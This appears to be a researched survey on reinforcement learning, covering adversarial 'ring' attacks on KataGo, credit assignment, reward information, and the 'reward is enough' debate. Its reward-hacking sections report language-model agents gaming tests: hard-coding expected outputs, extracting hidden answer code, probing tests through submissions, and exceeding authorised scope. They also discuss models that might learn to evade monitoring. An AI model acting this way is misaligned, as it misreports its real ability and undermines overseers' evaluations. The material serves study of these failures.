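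| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions added (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
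| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, adds that the 65% attacker won only 27% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. The separately trained attacker in the arms race almost stopped winning with a moderate increase in search. Each defence also worked well against the attacks used in its training. But new attackers kept finding other versions of the ring, all about equally easy for people to answer.

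In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network's input marks such forbidden moves, so the information it needed was available.

The vision transformer result is good evidence that the old network design was not the cause. The first ring attacker, which had trained only on KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation, though they did not test this directly. Both sides of a self-play game misjudge rings in the same way, so neither has a reason to aim for one, and training rarely produces the positions that would correct the error.

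Their results also leave room for a successful defence. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so a way to generate varied attacks with less computation might eventually allow a defence to cover the remaining weaknesses. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the two network designs and reports that the ring attacker's success rate fell substantially from 70.44%. However, KataGo's 2022 defence also held until the attacker trained against it. *Search-contempt* (2025) changes the search in chess self-play to favour positions the network evaluates wrongly. This addresses the suspected cause, but the change was meant to make training more efficient, which is easier to demonstrate than resistance to a determined attacker.

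### Language models that look for the answer

A language model that learns programming by reward can pass the tests by fixing the program, or by finding the published fix or reading the expected outputs. Anthropic's 2025 report on its Claude models, which Taucher (2025) quotes on a mathematics forum, gives the examples of writing the expected outputs directly into the program and writing code that works only for the tested cases.

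Cheating can make a model's ability very hard to measure. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on over 100 programming tasks. METR usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests.

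| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the four attempts are left out. None of these is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the four honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 puts it roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 a robust measurement.

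METR observed the finished model, so its results don't show that training by reward caused the cheating. Other work gives some evidence that it can. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes models obtaining published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair, and warns that training can reinforce this because the fixes pass the tests.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested frontier models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. They looked through the project's history for the fix, then inspected its stored data directly and searched the computer for newer copies of the code. Gui argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments where it worked. That seems plausible, since there was nothing to find in the test environment, but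 the experiment did not compare models trained with and without leaks.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts less weight on particular training environments. In its tests, frontier models that had not been trained on the tasks earned high visible scores while doing worse on hidden safety objectives. Further reinforcement learning did not correct this. The paper concludes that the problem comes from optimising an imperfect score with a capable model. Both explanations could be true, since a model that has never seen a task may have learned from many imperfect scores on other tasks.

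### How often it happens

The published rates depend heavily on the test. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking* gives METR's figure for OpenAI's o3 as 1–2% of attempts, with a rate 43 times higher when the model could see the scoring function. This comes from a machine-written summary, so it deserves some caution. Anthropic uses impossible tasks, where the model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists these rates:

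| Test | Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible programming problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in all four comparisons, but the individual differences may be unreliable. The programming rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per rate. If so, the standard error of the difference between 45.0% and 37.5% is about 11 percentage points. The instruction not to cheat seems to reduce cheating in three of the four cases, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it on computer-use tasks.

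Developers also try to reduce cheating during training. Xiaomi turned examples of its model's cheating into training data, prepared the environments to prevent leaks, searched them for further loopholes and audited the model's behaviour throughout. One reason to act early is that cheating can spread. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which training on harmless reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking, and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. Longterm Wiki credits Anthropic with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that it does not learn to treat cheating as part of its character. This reportedly reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, a figure that does not measure the change in hacking itself.

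### Better rewards, varied training and monitoring

The evidence supports part of the optimistic view that these are ordinary engineering faults, and that developers can correct the reward, vary the training and watch for misbehaviour.

A reward for finishing the race would probably have corrected the boat's behavior, but changing the reward would not have helped in CoinRun or Go, where it already measured the right thing. In programming, sealing off the answers stops cheating from working, but Gui's results suggest that models will keep trying. If Gui's explanation is correct, training in sealed environments should gradually remove the habit, because the attempts would stop earning reward.

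Varied training worked well in CoinRun, where the researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem. More variety was needed in a maze game where the agent had learned to head for the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the reward at random within a region around that corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Designers can also miss an ambiguity altogether. An agent trained to reach a yellow line could succeed by following either colour or shape. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

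With human or computer opponents, the number of possible weaknesses is much larger. In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026), agents that trained against opponents in the fighting game Street Fighter were mostly harder to exploit than one that trained in single-player mode. But a specially trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against the agents from every method tested. This result and the nine-round arms race in Go are good evidence that training against varied opponents reduces weaknesses, but that the methods tried so far do not remove them.

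Monitoring has had some success too. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and shared its records of incidents. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. But METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

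OpenAI released such a model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI says Astra never tried to exceed its authorised scope in testing, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did so 48% of the time. Transformer reports that Astra also scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems, in conditions like those before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate that incident, was not encouraged by the sudden fall to about zero.

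The fall could mean that the training removed the tendency to cheat, or only the kinds of cheating the tests can detect. Astra's written reasoning is less help in determining which than Sol's was. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found a substantial drop in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. METR says that ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

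## How the systems traced reward back to decisions

Even a reward that measures exactly what its designers want doesn't show which decisions earned it. The table compares how the main systems handled this problem. It leaves out AlphaEvolve, which uses scores to select programs, not to train a policy. It includes AlphaFold 2 for contrast, since that is the only case with no sequence of decisions to credit.

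| System | Human data | Source of reward | When it arrives | Decisions per reward | Simulator | How credit reaches decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | None at first, hand-designed inputs later | Game result | End of game | 50 to 60 | Exact rules and dice | Bootstrapped values |
| DQN | None | Changes in score | During play | A few to several hundred | Atari emulator | Bootstrapped values, discounting |
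| AlphaGo | 160,000 games | Game result | End of game | About 150 | Exact rules | Policy gradient, values learned from final results |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | None | Game result | End of game | About 80 (chess) or 150 (Go) | Exact rules | Search, values learned from final results |
| MuZero | None | Game result or Atari points | End of game, or during play in Atari | As for AlphaZero or DQN | Real game for play, learned model for search | Search, learned values |
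| OpenAI Five | None, but hand-chosen reward weights | Game events and result | Throughout | Varies, with 20,000 decisions per game | The game itself | Policy gradient, learned values, discounting |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 games | Game result, bonuses for following human strategies | Mainly at the end | About 1,600 | The game itself | Policy gradient, values based on both players' information |
| AlphaTensor | None, but artificial solved examples | −1 per multiplication, penalty for unfinished work | Every move and at the end | 1, but good and useless moves earn the same | Exact arithmetic | Search, learned values |
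| AlphaDev | None | Correctness and speed | Once output is partly correct | At most a few dozen | Running the program | Search, learned values |
| Tokamak controller | None | Closeness to targets | Every step | 1 | Approximate physics | Learned values |
| AlphaProof | Text, 300,000 proof steps, about 1 million problems | Lean's check, −1 per tactic | End of proof | All the tactics in a proof | Lean | Search, credit only for tactics in the accepted proof |
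| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Web pages and books | Known answers and tests | End of response | Up to about 65,000 tokens | None needed | Comparison with the group average |
| AlphaFold 2 | About 100,000 known structures | No reward, but an error for every atom | After each prediction | No decisions to credit | None | Gradients from the correct answer |

The figures for board games count both players' moves. AlphaStar's assumes a ten-minute game and one decision every 370 milliseconds.

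The systems that started without human examples could all practise easily, usually in an exact simulator. When a system made more than 1,000 decisions before the final result, its designers also gave it other guidance. AlphaStar learned from human games, OpenAI Five received intermediate rewards, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text.

### What each method costs

Pignatelli and colleagues describe bootstrapping as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance. A later estimate varies less than the final result, but it may be wrong.

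Most methods also give more credit to recent decisions. In TD(λ) with λ at 0.9, a position 50 steps before a surprise gets about 0.5% of the adjustment that the latest position gets. If an early move decided the game and the next 49 were irrelevant, the program will at first mostly adjust the wrong estimates.

TD-Gammon's value estimates were often inaccurate but still ranked moves correctly. By contrast, *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a study of language-model agents, found that a value network could keep predicting returns well overall while becoming less reliable at ranking actions, especially those far from the final result.

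Search replaces some of this estimation with calculation, which takes a lot of computing. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, so at 150 moves per game, its 4.9 million games took more than a trillion simulations. Search also needs an exact simulator or an accurate learned model. It can fail when the value network misjudges all the positions the search reaches in the same way, as with KataGo's rings.

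Shaped rewards require little computation, but they depend on the designers knowing which events lead to success. They fail when an agent can earn more by collecting them than by finishing the task, as the boat in CoastRunners could.

Discounting takes almost no computation, but it gives too little credit to an early decision that determines a late result. If each token counted as one step under OpenAI Five's longest horizon, a reward at the end of a 65,000-token response would keep only about 0.003% of its value at the first token. DeepSeek's method instead gives every token in a response the same credit.

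Group averages don't require a value network but need several complete attempts at the same task. If the model completes a task 2% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them.

### How much information a result contains

A win or a loss answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one *bit* of information. A predictable result carries less. If a program wins with probability $p$, the average information per result is

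$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A win-or-loss result carries 1 bit of information when the chance of winning, $p$, is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1% or 99%. Self-play keeps the two sides evenly matched, so each result carries close to 1 bit.

The 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run therefore gave at most 4.9 million bits of information about who won, or roughly 0.6 megabytes. Search supplied much more to learn from, because it produced a probability for every legal move in every position.

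In the earlier example with three candidate moves, the network gave them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search changed these to 24%, 75% and 1%. The *relative entropy* measures the size of this correction in bits:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} = 0.24\log_2\frac{0.24}{0.6}+0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.3}+0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.1}\approx 0.64$$

If all 150 positions in a game had corrections of this size, the search would supply about 96 bits and the game's result at most one. The real figure will differ, since corrections vary in size and those for neighbouring positions overlap.

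AlphaGo Zero's only reward still came at the end of the game. The search calculated its probabilities from the rules, which determine the position after each move, and from the network's values, which came from the results of earlier games. Similarly, the rules and the position in a chess problem already determine the solution, but a player has to work through the variations to find it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with final rewards and no search. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that these rewards contained 5.3 million bits of information, one for each response.

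### Why credit is hard to assign

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the difficulty to three properties of a task, which they call depth, density and breadth.

Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. In one standard test, an agent has to pick up a key long before it reaches the door the key opens. The key is useful only if the agent later opens the door, so the credit for picking it up depends on the agent's later actions. In other tasks, the early action settles the outcome by itself, and the agent has to learn to ignore everything it did afterwards.

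Density is low when few actions affect the outcome. This is different from delay, since actions can affect results often but late. Pignatelli and colleagues call a task $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Z\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(Z\mid s)\big)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $Z$ is the return and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the relative entropy. The expression measures how much knowing the action $a$ changes the prediction of the return from state $s$. It averages this change over the agent's decisions, using the policy that makes the average largest.

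Suppose an episode has 100 decisions and 99 of them make no difference. The remaining decision is between two doors, one that always wins and one that always loses. If an agent picks a door at random, its choice changes the chance of winning from 50% to either 0% or 100%, which is one bit of information about the outcome. The average over all 100 decisions is 0.01 bits.

Density can be low because the environment is very random, or because only a few sequences of actions reach the goal, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Exploration was the main obstacle in that game, but Pignatelli and colleagues note that experiments often cannot cleanly separate failures of exploration from failures of credit assignment.

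Breadth is the number of different routes to the same result. Having many routes usually makes a task easier to complete, but no single decision is necessary, so each one gets little credit. Common methods, including PPO, stop exploring once they have found a few good routes, so their estimates for the others are inaccurate. The agent may then behave with little variety and cope badly when its environment changes.

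A language-model agent can face all of these problems in one task. Suppose it spends three hours fixing a bug in a program. Misreading a file in the first ten minutes may spoil the rest of its work. Many of its commands only list files or repeat earlier searches, and dozens of different repairs would pass the tests. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, gives the example of an agent that saves a note to its memory. The credit for saving the note depends on the later step that uses it.

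### Credit for individual steps

Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), calls credit assignment the shared bottleneck in training language models to reason and to act as agents.

One remedy is to ask people to judge each step. Lightman and colleagues trained one model to judge every step of a mathematical solution and another to judge only the final answer. *The Horizon Gap* reports that the step-level model performed significantly better but required 800,000 human labels for training. The study compared the models as judges, so it is weaker evidence about how well either would work as a source of reward.

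Automatic re-sampling estimates a step's contribution without human labels. The training system has the model finish the task several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compares the success rates. If two of eight continuations succeed from before the step and six of eight from after it, the step's estimated contribution is $0.75-0.25=0.5$. Tesauro compared TD-Gammon's opening moves in much the same way.

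The standard error of this estimate is about 0.22, so eight continuations are enough to reliably detect only large effects. They also take a lot of computation. If a task has 20 steps and each continuation covers half the task on average, running eight from each step takes as much as 80 complete attempts.

*TRACE* (2026) cites work by Setlur and colleagues that used re-sampling to assign values to the steps within single answers. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 method by Choudhury that used re-sampling to train a judge for agents. Re-sampling is harder with agents because they may have changed files or sent messages, so the training system has to restore their whole environment as well as their text.

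A trained model can estimate a step's value without replaying the task each time. *From Outcomes to Steps* introduces SCALE, a method in which a value network predicts the chance that the agent will eventually succeed. An action that raises the prediction from 40% to 70% gets positive credit for the increase. SCALE gives these estimates less weight when the network is less reliable. It improved performance on five sets of agent tasks with three underlying models and added only modest training overhead.

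Other methods avoid a separate value network. GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combines the credit for a whole attempt with a noisier comparison of individual steps. Their weights depend on how improbable the model's response was at that step. If the attempt's credit is +1 and the step's is −0.5, the combined credit is +0.7 when the step comparison has a weight of 20% and −0.2 when it has a weight of 80%.

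GACA needs no extra attempts, because the model already calculates the probabilities as it works. GACA had the highest average success rates among the methods compared on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The tests used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead has a language model review a finished attempt and revise the value of each step. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) adjusts each step's credit using the environment's immediate response and a record of repeated failures, so an agent can get less credit for repeating a failed command.

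These experiments are good evidence that assigning credit to individual steps can work better than giving a single final reward. They are weaker evidence about tasks that take hours, since a person could finish many of the ALFWorld and WebShop tasks in minutes. Each method's developers ran their own comparisons, so the results don't establish which method is best.

Learned judges also bring back the problem of reward hacking. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a language model whose reward suddenly became perfect although its solutions had turned into nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh". The judge was another language model, and its training data had included no such text. Developers can add the nonsense to the judge's training as a wrong answer, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other weaknesses. He thinks training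 against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

A value network like SCALE's should be safer in this respect than a judge that gives the final reward, because the real results of later attempts keep correcting the network, and the judge has no such check.

### The argument that final rewards are inefficient

Karpathy calls training on a final reward "sucking supervision through a straw", because the model may get only one number for a minute of work. He says a person would instead review the solution and work out which parts went well. But he considers imitation alone, the earlier alternative, much worse.

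In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much less information a language model gets from reward than from predicting text. When a model learns to predict text, each token gives it at most about 16 bits of information at the start of training and about 3 bits later. A pass-or-fail reward after 10,000 tokens gives at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than the 3 bits from prediction. Ord guesses that an agent might produce a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, which would make the ratio 3 million.

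Ord accepts that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may not use all the information it receives. Rewards for partial success could also carry more than one bit. He suggests that training by reward can make a model highly skilled at the tasks it covers, but that because it provides so little information, the improvement will spread less to other tasks.

The main reply is that some bits are much more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that most of the information in text is about wording, while a reward for completing a task is only about success. It notes that training by reward can produce large improvements in as few as ten updates. Repeatedly training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. The enzyme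 experiment with ProtRL found a similar advantage for reward over imitation.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change to a model could be and still improve its reasoning. They kept the 7.6 billion weights of a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fixed and trained only 13 additional numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model went through 7,500 school mathematics problems three times, giving four answers to each problem every time. This produced 90,000 rewards, which carried at most 90,000 bits of information.

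Training by reward raised the model's score on similar problems from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues argue that a written solution doesn't show which of its details matter, so the model has to learn them all. With reward, the useful features correlate with success, and the irrelevant ones cancel out over many attempts.

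The 15-point gain may exaggerate what the model learned. In another table in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on these problems, so the starting score evidently depends on how researchers run the test. The average over six mathematics tests is more informative. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with all the weights trained, so training those 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full gain. The comparison with written solutions is also imperfect, because the model did not write them. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen models may already have been trained on similar problems.

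Thinking Machines found a similar pattern with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On mathematics problems, training about 3 million added weights by reward worked as well as training all 8 billion weights of the full model. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits.

These results are consistent with both Ord's calculation and the reply to it. The rewards contained little information, but that was enough because the model already had most of the necessary ability. The essay accepts that reward could not teach a model a language from scratch, and says that programs such as AlphaZero needed so much experience because they had to learn everything from reward. That explanation fits DQN better than AlphaZero, whose search provided targets for every move.

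How much more training helps is also disputed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses test results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that it takes 10,000 times more computation in training by reward to get the same gain as 100 times more computation while answering. He concludes that further progress will depend mainly on longer and more expensive answers.

Returns would fall faster only if each bit took more and more computation to obtain as training continued, which could happen if the tasks kept getting longer. The small amount of information in each reward does not by itself have this effect. If every bit took 10,000 times as much computation, every improvement would need more computation, but a further tenfold increase in training would still bring the same gain as before.

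Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that there is little data on how training by reward scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. If it keeps falling, longer answers may make the newest abilities expensive only at first.

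## Whether maximising reward is enough for intelligence

How efficiently a system learns from reward is a separate question from whether reward could be enough to produce intelligence at all. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that it could. The authors, all then at DeepMind, include David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Richard Sutton, who developed TD(λ). The debate about their paper involves three claims:

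- The *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton proposed in 2004, is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.
- The *reward-is-enough hypothesis* is that an agent that maximises even a simple reward in a rich environment will have the abilities of intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill.
- The *trial-and-error conjecture* is that learning from experience is the practical way to build such an agent.

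Each claim could be true without the others. An agent that pursues a simple goal, such as finding food, might become intelligent even if some subtle goals have no matching reward. Trial and error might also take too long to produce a perfect reward maximiser, even if such an agent would be intelligent.

### Goals that a standard reward cannot express

A standard reward function is *Markov*, meaning the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward function. One example is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

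A smaller case shows why. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. The designer wants it to make a different choice in each room, in either order. Let the rewards for left and right be $a_L$ and $a_R$ in the first room and $b_L$ and $b_R$ in the second. Then

$$(a_L+b_R)+(a_R+b_L)=(a_L+b_L)+(a_R+b_R)$$

The left side is the total score of the two acceptable plans, and the right side is the total score of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable plans scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. But both sides add up the same four numbers, so they are equal, and no choice of rewards can produce that ranking.

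Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient method that either finds a reward for a task or shows that none exists.

The designer can solve the two-room problem by giving the agent a memory, so that the state in the second room includes the earlier choice and the reward can favour the opposite one. Another of their results is harder to avoid. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know exactly where an agent will operate may therefore be unable to write the right reward, even with a clear goal.

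Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis holds. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them, and proved that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, even if only as equally good | Justice and mercy, if neither is better and they are not equal |
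| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into A and B doesn't change which is better | High earnings with a limit on average energy use |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priority for safety over speed |
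| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event can shrink a preference between later events by a fixed factor, but not reverse it | Choosing differently in two rooms |

The first four conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice. Alone, they guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the entire history so far. Adding the fifth makes the reward Markov. The two-room task violates the fifth condition because the better turn in the second room is the opposite of the one taken in the first.

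The energy limit shows how a sensible goal can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 50 and uses 10, plan B earns 100 and uses 20, and plan C leaves the taxi parked. A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the company tosses a coin each day to choose between C and one of the other plans. Mixing A with C earns 25 and uses 5 units on average. Mixing B with C earns 50 and uses 10, which is within the limit, so B is now the better choice.

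Engineers set limits like this all the time, so the reward hypothesis does not seem to hold for every goal people have, though it does hold for the large class of goals that meet the five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that a reward can represent only goals whose values are all comparable and measurable on a common scale.

### Several aims in one number

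Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents must balance conflicting aims, and that adding these into one number loses something important. Suppose a delivery robot can follow a fast plan that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a safe plan that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or a compromise that scores 4 for each. If speed has a weight of $w$ and safety a weight of $1-w$, the three plans score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Either the fast plan or the safe plan always scores at least 5, so the compromise never scores highest, whatever the weights.

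This is a limit of weighted sums, and other ways of combining the scores into a single number avoid it. If the robot's reward were the lower of its two scores, the compromise would get 4 and the other plans would get 0.

Absolute priorities are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a robot loses a million points for an accident and gains one for each minute saved. It will accept a 1 in 2 million risk of an accident to save a minute, because the expected loss is only half a point. A larger penalty only lowers the risk it will accept. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can always pick out a chosen set of fixed policies, while a single reward often can't. In the two-room task, for example, the designer could count left turns and right turns separately and require one of each. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this flexibility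 comes from breaking at least one of their five conditions.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and their brains value food more when they are hungry. But a single reward can also depend on the state of the body, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution produced animals with many drives, but they think designing the separate rewards directly is more practical. An agent that keeps its rewards separate can adapt quickly when its users' priorities change, and can explain which aim it sacrificed for another.

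Their objection is therefore stronger as design advice than as proof that one number can't produce intelligence. A single combined reward was enough to train the tokamak controller to track several targets at once, but people had to decide how to combine the targets.

### From Go to the natural world

Silver and colleagues argue that abilities appear without any reward of their own, because the agent needs them to earn a different reward. This is a stronger claim than that some reward exists for every ability. It would be easy, for example, to teach an agent to name objects by rewarding it for naming them correctly.

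The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. To do this well in a forest, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The forest makes all these abilities necessary, so an animal that is very good at reducing its hunger there must have them. The same reasoning applies to many other rewards. An agent that received +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. The choice of reward may therefore matter little, provided the environment is rich enough.

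Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero as evidence that maximising one reward can produce many skills. Earlier researchers had worked on Go's openings, shapes, tactics and endgames separately, with different methods, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning, learned all of these skills together, along with how to balance attack and defence, which nobody had formalised well. The same method produced different skills in chess. Silver and colleagues conclude that reward was enough in a simple environment such as Go, and that richer environments could yield further abilities, perhaps all those that make up intelligence.

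AlphaZero is good evidence that one reward can produce many skills within a game. But it had a perfect simulator, an evenly matched opponent and a clear result after every game, none of which is reliably available in the natural world.

Results from harder games don't support a simple extrapolation. AlphaStar relied on human games and OpenAI Five on intermediate rewards, although the Generals.io agent needed neither. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, so slow learning doesn't refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis, though it is a problem for the trial-and-error conjecture.

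Maximising reward also does not guarantee that an agent will develop a particular ability, because it needs the ability only if it has no easier way to earn the reward. The boat in CoastRunners scored highly without learning to race. Bacteria have reproduced successfully for billions of years in the same natural world as people, without language or planning. Silver and colleagues can reply that a bacterium has very little capacity to learn, and that different bodies lead to different kinds of intelligence. If so, a rich environment and a simple reward are not enough by themselves, because much also depends on the agent.

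KataGo's weakness fits the hypothesis better. KataGo rarely needed to defend large rings of stones in self-play, and it did not learn to do so. If agents acquire only the abilities that their environment repeatedly requires, designers need to focus on building the environment rather than choosing the reward.

### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat calls Silver and colleagues' argument circular because they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

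Part of the argument is open to the charge of circularity, but the pebble example is not. Nothing in the definition of reward implies that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would learn to speak. Researchers could test the idea by placing agents in increasingly rich environments, with rewards that don't specify any particular ability, and measuring which abilities appear. Success would be informative, but failure would be much less so, because a defender could always say that the environment was too simple or the learning method too weak. Silver and colleagues allow for undiscovered learning methods, which makes their hypothesis very hard to refute.

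Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among actions that already exist. A mouse in a cave, for example, doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero depended on the structure its designers had built in. Roitblat sees no evidence that it could have learned Monopoly, and it could not have chosen a different way to represent a problem.

Selection can still produce something new when the agent combines simple actions into long sequences. AlphaTensor's designers supplied the permitted moves but not the multiplication algorithms it found. Roitblat's point does hold for the set of moves, which AlphaTensor could not change. A reader commented under the article that inherited abilities are no objection, because survival and reproduction shaped those too. Silver and colleagues similarly accept that some knowledge must come from evolution or, in a machine, from its designers,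 because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn.

### What a system trained by reward seeks

Even if reward produces intelligent behaviour, the resulting system may not be trying to get reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward mainly strengthens the computations that lead to it. In the policy-gradient update, reward affects only how the weights change. The policy network takes the current state as input and need not represent reward. Once training stops, the policy can keep working without reward.

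Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and find the bin. Later the robot works out that pressing the button causes the reward. Turner argues that it would probably not press the button, because training had strengthened its decisions about rubbish, not about reward. Pressing the button might also train the robot to stop collecting rubbish, which would work against what it now pursues.

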